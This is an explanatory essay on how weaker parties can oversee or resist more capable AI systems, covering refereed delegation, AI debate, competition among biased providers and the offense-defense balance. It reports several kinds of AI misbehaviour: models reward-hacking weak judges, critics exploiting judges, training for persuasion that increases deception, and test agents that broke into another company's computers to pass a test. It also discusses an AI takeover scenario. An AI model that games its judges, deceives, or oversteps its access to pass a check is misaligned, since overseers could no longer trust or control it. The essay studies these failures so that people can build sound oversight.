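Suppose the small model on the patient's phone can't tell whether the insurer has quoted the doctor's notes fairly. A second system, as capable as the insurer's, reads the same notes and objects that page 40 contradicts the quoted passage. The small model or the patient then only has to read page 40 to check the objection. A weaker party therefore doesn't need to match a powerful system if an equally powerful rival will expose that system's errors.

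### Finding one false step in a million

Help from stronger systems is most reliable in long calculations. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a client with a weak computer who asks several powerful servers to run a program. The method, called refereed delegation, guarantees that the client can identify the correct result as long as at least one server is honest, even if the client doesn't know which one.

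Suppose the program takes 1,048,576 steps and two servers report different results. The client can't rerun the whole program but can run a single step. Both servers began with the same input, so their records agree at the start and disagree at the end. The client looks for the point where they part:

1. The client asks both servers what the computer's memory contained after step 524,288, the halfway point.
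2. If the answers match, the client keeps the second half of the program. If they differ, it keeps the first half. Either way, the remaining stretch begins with agreement and ends with disagreement.
3. The client asks about the midpoint of that stretch, and so on. Each question halves the number of steps in dispute, so one step remains after 20 questions.
4. The client runs that step itself and sees which server got it wrong.

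A dishonest server can't avoid detection by lying during the search. The honest server's record is correct, so whenever the two servers agree on the memory before the disputed step, that memory is correct. The program allows only one next state from there, and the honest server has reported it, so the dishonest server's different answer must be wrong. More lies would only move the dispute to another step where the dishonest server is wrong.

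A program's memory may be too large to send, so the servers send short fingerprints of it. *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022) describes a similar search for blockchains, in which the fingerprints form a tree. The client starts at the root and, at each level, moves down the first branch where the two trees differ.

The number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a billion steps would take about 30 questions. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) reports that a prototype for Windows programs was practical on real cloud servers. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), competing providers now use one protocol of this type commercially.

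If anyone may submit a result, dishonest parties could flood the client with false ones and exhaust the honest party that has to refute them. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a scheme in which the honest party's work grows at most logarithmically with the number of dishonest parties. But no scheme of this kind helps if every server is dishonest, because servers that all report the same false result give the client no disagreement to examine.

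A patient could use refereed delegation to challenge an insurer's miscalculation of a co-payment that is set by fixed rules. Disputes over whether a scan is "medically necessary" are harder to settle this way, because the two systems aren't running the same program and no rule determines the next step.

### From calculations to arguments

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which two AI systems receive a question or a proposed action and take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, and the systems learn by playing against copies of themselves.

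In the patient's case, the insurer's system might claim that the patient never tried physiotherapy. The rival points to six months of sessions in the notes. The insurer's system replies that those sessions treated a different injury, and the rival cites the page that names the same knee. The judge only has to read that page, although the notes may run to hundreds.

People hope debate will help a weaker judge because refuting a lie may be easier than telling one convincingly. A liar has to keep the whole story consistent with the evidence, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. But some lies are simple and take a long argument to refute, so whether refutation is easier depends on the question and the judge.

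Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show how much two debaters could add to a judge's abilities. Work is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size, such as its square or cube. A judge limited to polynomial work can settle the questions in a class called P without help. If an adviser may supply evidence, the same judge can settle questions in NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof short enough for the judge to check, as with the factors of a large number.

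With two competing advisers, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether White can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A written proof might need a reply to every sequence of moves Black could make, which would make it far too long to read. In a debate, the adviser who says White can win plays White, and the other plays Black. The judge only has to follow one game and see who wins. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true.

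Computer scientists generally believe, but haven't proved, that PSPACE contains questions outside NP. The theorem also requires perfect play, which may take far more computing power than either debater has. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore designed debates in which the side with the right answer can win using limited computation.

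The judge may also have little time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of points in the transcript that the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. A tired human reviewer would still have to judge those points correctly.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) tried debate with human debaters and judges, and improved the rules as problems came up. But a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The researchers found no fix for this problem, known as obfuscated arguments.

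Suppose the insurer's system defends its refusal in 100 plausible steps, exactly one of which is false. The rival has good evidence that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step is false, and perhaps the insurer's system can't either. If the rival can challenge only one step and picks it at random, it finds the false one 1% of the time.

The judge has no good way to deal with this. If it accepted every argument in which nobody could find a flaw, dishonest arguments would win, but if it rejected a long argument whenever the opponent insisted that there was a flaw somewhere, sound arguments would lose too. The two servers avoided the problem because they had run the same program and could compare their records, but the rival has no record of its own to compare with the insurer's 100 steps.

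Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed an answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, and no longer has to identify the false one. The prover then chooses the claim whose estimate it thinks is most wrong. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. The prover earns rewards for exposing bad estimates.

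In the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true. It would then expect one to be false, which is reason enough to doubt a conclusion that needs all 100. The prover could gain by picking the false step, where the estimate is badly wrong. But it can't do so reliably if it doesn't know which step that is, so the difficulty of finding the flaw now hampers the prover, which created it.

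*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) sets out several assumptions that this protection depends on. The prover must be able to break a true claim into pieces that the judge can check, within a manageable number of rounds. The estimator must respond as well as possible to the prover's tactics. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the pieces don't drastically change the verdict on the whole.

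The stability condition can exclude honest arguments. If a sound argument has 100 steps that must all hold, and the estimator is 99% sure of each, treating the steps as independent leaves only a 37% chance that the conclusion is true. An honest system would have to find a shorter argument or several separate lines of support, and some true claims may have neither.

Guan and Hou trained language models to play the two roles on reading questions, but the models failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. Instead, they exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what training can teach. But their debaters started from a model with only about a billion parameters, which may have been too weak for the task, so the trial is weak evidence of how frontier models would do.

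### Experiments up to 2024

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer, right or wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier results as mixed. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate on difficult questions about stories. In 2023, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that, under those conditions, debates between stronger models could also help weaker models acting as judges.

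A 2024 experiment led by Zachary Kenton found that when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from debaters showing the judge evidence it couldn't otherwise see, rather than from the judge reasoning better about evidence it already had.

Some comparisons also understated how well consultancy can work. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the model judge in one earlier experiment accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. He, Arnesen and Rein used a better calibrated judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). That judge still became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled, though it again could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

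### What newer experiments found

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debates about controversial factual claims. Human judges were 70.1% accurate, about the same as GPT-4o at 69.8%. Models that judged in the role of a particular person did best, at 78.5%, when the debaters knew about that role. These results are encouraging for weaker parties who might have to rely on a model as the judge, but later results are less so.

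In a study by Carro and colleagues, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each debater made three statements of up to 100 words. The judges chose between a true and a false claim before reading the debate and again afterwards. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, which helps explain why their accuracy before the debate was below 50%.

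| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Consultancy didn't help the human judges, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate helped them, but they were still only modestly better than chance. Combining their verdicts in group votes that gave more weight to confident members worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate added no significant improvement.

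Gemma-3-4B did worse after reading the debate than before, which is worrying because a patient might run a small model like this at home. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to overturn an existing belief. The models probably knew many of the facts already, so the experiment may understate how much debate would help them with a patient's records, which they have never seen.

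In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a model judge. In their version, one strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They tested five pairs of strong and weak models and scored the judges on a 100-point scale that weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally.

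The critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairs, though one of those gains shrank to 7 points with simpler instructions. It had no significant effect in the other two pairs, where the judges were GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the pairs that failed, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. In a June update that added mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge has to be above some threshold of ability. Engels and colleagues had likewise estimated that debate generally works less well as the gap in ability widens.

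Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. A patient might therefore get most of the benefit of a debate by asking one strong model for its best objection to the refusal and checking that objection against the notes.

### Training with a weaker judge

Debate can also shape a model's behavior during training. When a weaker AI judge scores a model's answers, the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of giving better answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge, which saw either the solution alone or the solution and a critique. The same model wrote both the solutions and the critiques, and as critic it received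 a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers, which the judge never had, reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training on the true answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, but without it, accuracy later fell while the judge's scores kept rising. In that case, a developer who didn't know the true answers couldn't have told when to stop training.

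The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials with no length limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker still, letting the first side rebut the critique improved the results, although rebuttals hadn't helped in Elasky's experiments. Rebuttals may matter more when the critic has learned to mislead the judge. These experiments were all in mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong. A persuasive debater may find it easier to mislead a judge about medical necessity.

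### How far a human judge can be swayed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how strongly AI systems can influence people, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems competed against humans who included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses.

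In conversations about British policy, the elite debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. The AI systems moved it by a further 4.6 points. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by 21 pence.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with elite debaters who had received extra coaching. The people it spoke to were poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were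 inaccurate.

The shift in opinion that AI had caused mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. That would do little to help a patient whose reviewer had to decide the same day.

These people heard from one persuader, with no opponent to correct false claims, so the experiments resemble consultancy more than debate. The experiments also measured changes of opinion rather than mistakes about facts. But they suggest that if the insurer's system debated a much weaker one, it could make more claims than the weaker system could answer, and the judge might not notice which were false. Limits on length and speed would reduce this advantage, though Kenton and colleagues warn that a tight word limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

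### Getting a strong rival that wants to win

The patient may be able to afford a model about as strong as the insurer's. The insurer rents its model from a company that also sells to the public, and one critique from a similar model costs far less than running a claims department. A customer in a dispute with an AI developer is worse off, since outsiders can't rent the developer's internal models. The patient's model also needs access to the notes, because it can't point the judge to page 40 of them if it has only the refusal letter.

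Even if the patient can rent a model, it may not argue the patient's side. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind persuasive systems could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If the insurer and the patient rent from the same company, that company could weaken the patient's case without changing the insurer's system. Competition between providers might discourage this if users can detect it.

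The rival must also have a reason to look for errors. A system that gains nothing from winning may not search very hard, and one that gains more by cooperating with its opponent may not object at all. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) studies how to make truthful calculation the best choice for two self-interested servers, instead of assuming that one of them is honest.

A system trained to win won't necessarily argue for the truth, either. Late in DeepMind's training, the critic rarely admitted that a solution was correct, even when instructed to. A rival system arguing for a patient, if paid for every successful objection, would attack proper refusals as well as improper ones. The judge can cope with this if objections are easy to check, as they are when they cite a specific page.

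Payment for success also gives the rival less reason to look as improper refusals become rarer. Suppose the rival spends $2 to review a refusal thoroughly and earns $50 for each improper one it exposes. It profits only if more than 4% of refusals are improper. If the threat of exposure cuts that share from 10% to 2%, the rival loses money and stops looking, and the insurer can return to its old practice. Patients or a regulator could avoid this by paying the rival a regular fee and occasionally including a refusal they know to be improper, to test whether it still reviews carefully.

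## Competition among AI providers for the user's choice

Suppose every AI assistant on the market comes from a company with a stake in medical disputes. One company earns most of its money from insurers and wants patients to accept refusals of coverage. Another earns money from scanning clinics and wants patients to appeal even when they have no case. The patient can't trust either assistant but can choose between them. A company that gives bad advice may lose the patient, and its influence over the patient's decisions, to its competitor.

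Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, worked out when this threat is enough to produce good advice. In their model, a user must choose an action, and the best one depends on facts she doesn't know. Several AI systems know more about those facts, although she may know things they don't. Each provider cares about what the user does, unlike a system in a debate, whose only goal is to win the judge's verdict.

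Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its system will reply at any point in any conversation. This represents training and releasing a model. The user sees the rules, decides how to question the systems, and then acts. In a Nash equilibrium, no provider could do better by changing only its own rule. Collina and colleagues compare what the user gets in such an equilibrium with what she would get from a single system whose goals exactly matched hers.

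### The condition

Write u(a, y) for how good action a is for the user when the facts are y, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Uᵢ(a, y) for how good it is for provider i. The theorems require weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every possible state of the facts

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Some fixed mixture of the providers' preferences, plus a constant, must come within ε of the user's. The constant doesn't affect anyone's choices because it shifts the value of every outcome by the same amount.

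The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the providers' preferences. It resembles the range of colours a painter can mix from a few tins. Red, yellow and white paint make many oranges and pinks, but they can't make green. The user's preferences need to lie in or near this set, but no provider has to share them. Adding a provider can widen the set but never narrow it. The user doesn't have to know the weights or mix anything herself.

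Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs, and each maker's system scores a prescription by the patient's health, plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes that maker's drug. The biases cancel in the average of the two scores, which is health plus 0.1 whichever drug she prescribes. With c = −0.1, the average matches the doctor's own preferences, so ε is zero.

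A hypothetical example shows why this helps her. Suppose half of her patients do better on drug A and half on drug B. The right drug is worth 0.6 and the wrong one 0.5. Both systems can tell which drug is right for each patient, but the doctor can't, and without useful advice she prescribes A.

| What the doctor prescribes | Average health | Value to maker A | Value to maker B | Makers' average |
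|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to everyone | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| B to everyone | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| The right drug for each patient | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If maker A had the only system, that system would not reveal which patients need B. Maker B would then get only 0.55, which it could raise to 0.70 by releasing an honest system that the doctor would prefer. More generally, whenever average health is below 0.60, the makers' average is below 0.70, so at least one maker gets less than 0.70 and would gain by switching to an honest system. In every equilibrium, the doctor therefore does as well as she would with a perfectly loyal adviser.

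### What each theorem asks of the user

The first theorem assumes a user who consults all the systems, asks the best possible questions, updates her beliefs correctly and always takes the best action. If a perfectly loyal system could teach her which action is best, then in every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with that system.

The second theorem allows for a less calculating user. She honestly reports her current estimate of each action's value and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Her chance of picking an action with estimated value m is proportional to e^(λm), where λ measures how consistently she follows her estimates. If λ is 10 and she rates two actions at 0.6 and 0.5, she picks the better one 73% of the time. Her guarantee shrinks by 2ε, by a term for errors in her estimates, and, because she sometimes picks a worse action, by up to ln(n)/λ,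 where n is the number of actions.

To limit the estimation errors, Collina and colleagues assume that the user's and the systems' information mostly overlaps instead of being useful only in combination. The conversations must also be long. With two actions, their formula requires about 120 trillion rounds to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the user's estimates are within 0.1 of the truth. Real conversations might reach that accuracy far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

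In the third theorem, the user tests every system and then uses only the one that serves her best on average. She again loses at most 2ε, and the result needs no assumptions about how information is distributed or how much a loyal system could teach her. This setup is also the closest of the three to ordinary practice. For example, a hospital might try several products and then sign a contract with one supplier.

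Another example in the paper shows that consulting several biased advisers isn't enough on its own. A judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. One adviser wants convictions and the other wants acquittals, and each plans its advice as if the other didn't exist. The first reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The second calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones, which is just enough truth for the judge to follow its advice. She averages 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone. If the advisers took each other into account, she would get 2 in every equilibrium. A patient who asks three assistants the same question therefore benefits much more if the assistants' makers are competing for patients.

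### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of biased systems can match a user's preferences better than any single system. They had GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset and treated the scores as the user's preferences. They then created 100 imperfect providers by rewording the model's instructions. The best mixture of all 100 had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single provider's.

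A second test used people's average film ratings from the MovieLens dataset as the user's preferences. The best mixture cut the error by 71 to 75%, depending on whether the weights had to add up to 1. But a plain average did worse than the best single provider. Results were similar when the providers had very different outlooks, such as a utilitarian philosopher's or an action film fan's. In a third test, mixtures of nine language models' answers to American opinion surveys matched individual people better than any one model did.

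The ETHICS result is the weakest evidence, because the same model played both the user and the providers. A bias in GPT-4.1 mini would have affected both and would not have shown up as an error. All three tests also measured average error, whereas the condition limits the error for every action. A mixture could do well on average and still be far off on the one decision that matters to a patient.

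The market also has far fewer than 100 providers. If providers all try to serve the user and make independent, random errors, a formula in the paper gives a number of systems that is enough for the errors to average out. For two actions and two possible states of the facts, 254 systems are enough for a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1. Fewer might be enough with well-chosen weights. But with only a handful of major companies, users can't count on random errors cancelling out, and would have to hope that the companies have opposing interests, as the drug makers do.

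Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for three small tables of preferences, two invented and one based on MovieLens, with up to six providers. Each provider first offered the advice that would suit it best if it had no competitors, and the user picked the offer that was best for her. A provider she had passed over could then make a new offer if it was better for both of them than the current one, and this continued until no such offer was left. The user never got less than the theory guarantees, and usually got more. Adding a second provider was often enough for a significant gain. But these were calculations in which the user always knew what each offer was worth, so they don't show how real companies or customers would behave.

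### Biases that every provider shares

Suppose the maker of drug A also sponsors the second system, so each system's payoff is patient health, plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes A. Each gets 0.75 if she prescribes A to everyone and 0.70 if she learns the truth. Neither gains from being honest, so both can stay silent, and her patients' health stays at 0.55 even though she has two systems to choose from.

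The condition shows the same failure. Every mixture of the two systems' preferences is now health plus 0.2 for A and health alone for B, so no single constant can correct both. The best constant, −0.1, leaves ε at 0.1, and the guarantee falls from 0.60 to 0.40, which is less than the doctor would get by ignoring both systems. Adding a hundred more systems with the same sponsor would change nothing, but one capable system without that sponsor could tell the doctor what the others withhold.

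Biases that cancel on one question can add up on another. In the original example, neither drug maker earns anything if the doctor recommends exercise, so both companies' AI systems favour drugs over exercise even though they disagree about which drug. An assistant funded by insurers and one funded by clinics might balance each other on whether a patient should appeal, while both encourage the patient to keep consulting an assistant instead of calling a free advice line. If every AI company earns more when people use its products for longer, any mixture of the companies' interests will include an interest in longer use.

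Another possible shared bias is sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares this tendency across companies by giving the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and counting the considerations each model raised for and against the user's initial leaning. In the paper's main experiment, a sycophantic chatbot still made people's choices less polarised on average, so a shared bias doesn't always cause the expected harm.

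Competition can even create a shared bias. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. Unlike the doctor in the theorem, who knows how good each system's advice is, these audiences rewarded whatever appealed to them. If users reward flattery or confidence, every company has a reason to supply it.

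Coordination between providers can also undo the result. Suppose maker A values sales of its drug at 0.4 and maker B values its own at 0.1. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 cancel the biases, so the theorem applies. But maker A gains 0.15 if the doctor learns nothing, while maker B loses only 0.10, so A could pay B to keep quiet and both would be better off.

### One model for many users

Different users want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), a follow-up by Collina, Goel and colleagues, distinguishes between providers that can tailor their systems to each user and providers that offer everybody the same model. If the systems are tailored and a version of the same condition holds, every user does nearly as well in equilibrium as they would with a loyal system that knows what all the providers know.

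If each provider must offer the same model to everyone, competition can fail completely. Suppose two users would both benefit from learning some fact. The first provider gains 0.25 if user 1 learns it and 0.75 if user 2 doesn't, and the second provider has the same gains with the users swapped. If both providers stay silent, each gets 0.75. A provider that revealed the fact would reveal it to both users and get only 0.25. If the providers could tailor their models to each user, the first would inform user 1, the second would inform user 2, and both users would benefit.

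Collina and colleagues give open-weight models as an example of a single model for everybody, so these models free users from dependence on one company but don't give them this protection. Tailoring also relies on personal knowledge that a company could use to steer people. In the paper's theoretical model, competition prevents this because every provider can tailor its system equally well and users lose nothing by leaving. In practice, a new competitor knows far less about a user than their current provider does.

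### How competitive the field is

The most capable AI model changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports on Epoch AI's index of capability, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By mid-2026, the lead had changed 17 times, and the median leader had stayed on top for about seven weeks.

Some of these changes only replaced one model with another from the same company. For example, OpenAI's o3-pro follows its o3 in Epoch AI's table of record-setting models. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4's release in 2023. The lead still moves between companies often enough that a user who leaves one leading company can usually find a similarly capable model elsewhere.

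Market shares are spreading out more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. For paid access to language models, the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly the change from two equal-sized companies to five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, but the four largest companies together still had 81%. The paper calls this moderately concentrated, though the 2023 US merger guidelines classify any market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

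In a survey of 170 active users of AI assistants, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 82.4% used at least two, which it presents as a sign that switching is easy. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, also commonly use several models at once. But he concluded that the models differ enough for providers to keep some power over prices.

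Using a second assistant is easier than giving up the first and everything it has learned. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites mid-2025 data showing that closed models handled about 80% of the text on OpenRouter. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. The paper attributes much of the premium to reliability, integration and switching costs, though some customers were surely paying for the better performance. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter usage, also predicts that switching will become harder once people have built habits and workflows around a model.

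Even a small amount of effort to switch systems can stop the mechanism from working. An honest system improves the doctor's results by only 0.05. If switching to it takes effort that she counts as a loss of 0.06, she stays with the system that gives her no information, and maker B has no reason to offer an honest one. Letting people take their data with them, as Kapoor and colleagues propose, would make switching easier.

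She also has to know that the other system is better, and the employees in Anthropic's trading experiment mostly couldn't tell. A patients' charity could test every assistant on the same hundred past refusals whose outcomes are known, and publish how often each gave the right advice. It would need to keep the cases secret so that companies couldn't train for them. It would also have to repeat the test because companies update their systems all the time, whereas the theorems assume that a provider can't change its system after users have chosen it.

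## Defending against attack by a more capable system

A charity that tests AI assistants has to keep its test cases secret, and somebody could break into its computers to get them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers while looking for a way to pass the test. Bargaining, argument and competition can't restrain a system that behaves like this, so the weaker party has to keep it out or limit the damage. Most of the evidence on whether a weaker party can do so comes from computer security.

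### What favours each side

An attacker chooses when and where to strike, and needs only one weakness. Suppose a hospital has 100 devices and programs that outsiders can reach, and each independently has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that a particular attacker can use. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The attacker can also try thousands of times with little effort, while the hospital has to keep everything running.

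But after getting in, the attacker usually still has to find what it came for in an unfamiliar network and get it out. If this takes 30 steps and the hospital has a 5% chance of noticing each one, the attacker completes them all unnoticed 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). A more capable attacker might cut the hospital's chance to 1% per step, and would then go unnoticed 74% of the time. Both figures are calculated as if the chance of noticing each step were independent of the others, which is rarely true.

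Defenders know their own systems and can repair them before anybody attacks. They can divide a network so that one break-in doesn't open everything, and they can cut off access. Some defences work however large the capability gap is. A cancelled password is useless to any attacker, and no program can alter a backup disk that is unplugged and locked away. A small clinic can take both precautions without a strong AI model, although somebody has to cancel the password in time.

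### What happens when both sides invest more

AI helps both attackers and defenders search for flaws. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies how the advantage shifts as both sides invest more in a conflict. It uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both cases, growing investment favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

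Suppose, for example, that a software program has 20 flaws. The defender searches first and repairs the flaws it finds. The attacker can then use any flaw it finds that the defender missed. Each side independently finds the same share of the flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker finds, on average | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 62% |
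| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 62% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

Extra searching helps the attacker more at low levels of search, because the defender hasn't yet repaired most of the flaws that the attacker finds. At high levels, few flaws remain for the attacker to find.

A defender working for a weaker party doesn't have to be as good as the attacker. If a system had 20 flaws and the attacker could find them all, a defender with a 99% chance of repairing each one would leave the attacker a usable flaw only 18% of the time. With a 99.9% chance, that would fall to 2%. But a defender with only a 50% chance would leave the attacker ten flaws on average.

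Defense is harder in practice than in the example. Companies keep changing their software, which adds new flaws, and many users install repairs late or never. Attackers can also deceive employees, and nobody can list and block every way of doing that. It isn't clear how close today's software is to the point where more searching helps the defender, so better AI tools could make security worse for some years before they improve it.

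Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that AI will upset the balance between offense and defense, partly because the rate of deaths in conflict shows no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* finds this stability interesting but objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. If attacks became easier, for example, countries might fight less because they feared each other more.

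### Buterin's case for defence

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explains why he expects the long run to favour defenders strongly. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world, and in 2030 it kills almost everybody with biological weapons.

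Buterin mainly objects that only the leading AI grows more powerful in this scenario, while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people within hours that they are infected by a factor of 3, and even crude boosts to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut the spread by a factor of 18, so a disease that would otherwise pass from each patient to 15 others would pass to fewer than one and die out. He thinks a high chance that such an attack would partly fail is enough to deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose, though he doesn't claim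 that people would come through the attack unharmed.

In computer security, he expects developers to check their software before release with the same flaw-finding AI that attackers use. Some flaws would remain because people's intentions are hard to spell out, and others because nobody bothers to secure unimportant programs. He doesn't think either kind has to remain in the systems that keep people alive. He admits this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among experts.

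Buterin wants everyone to have an AI that runs on their own device and acts in their interests, to help them resist persuasion. A person facing a highly capable persuader would then have help from an analyser that is only slightly less capable. If there isn't time to give one to everybody, he would start with the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

He sets three conditions for this to work. Many local authorities, not all under the leading AI's control, must run physical security. The leading AI must be unable to disable all their defences at once by hacking. It also must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

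Buterin calls his arguments speculative and concedes that defence is unrealistic if one party gets very far ahead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, an AI twice as powerful as its rival stays twice as powerful, but if the growth rate itself rises, the leader pulls away. In the worst case, one party makes a sudden leap that lets it find all the other improvements first. He therefore supports slowing down the most advanced AI and spreading capability more widely, and opposes racing to build a single dominant AI in the hope that it will be benevolent.

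### Attacks that outrun the defence

Replying to Buterin in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, including one with biological weapons, and that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. But he thinks defenders probably couldn't overcome a six-month lead once AI is improving very fast, because the stronger AI might find an attack they hadn't considered or sabotage their preparations.

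Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. At least one of them would also need an AI that is loyal to people, and he expects that the extra work of making it loyal would set a company back by more than three months. The slightly weaker analyser that Buterin wants to put on everyone's side might therefore not exist. Kokotajlo adds that surviving an attack isn't the same as winning. If France protected its power grid from hacking, it would still face an army of robots from the world's largest economies.

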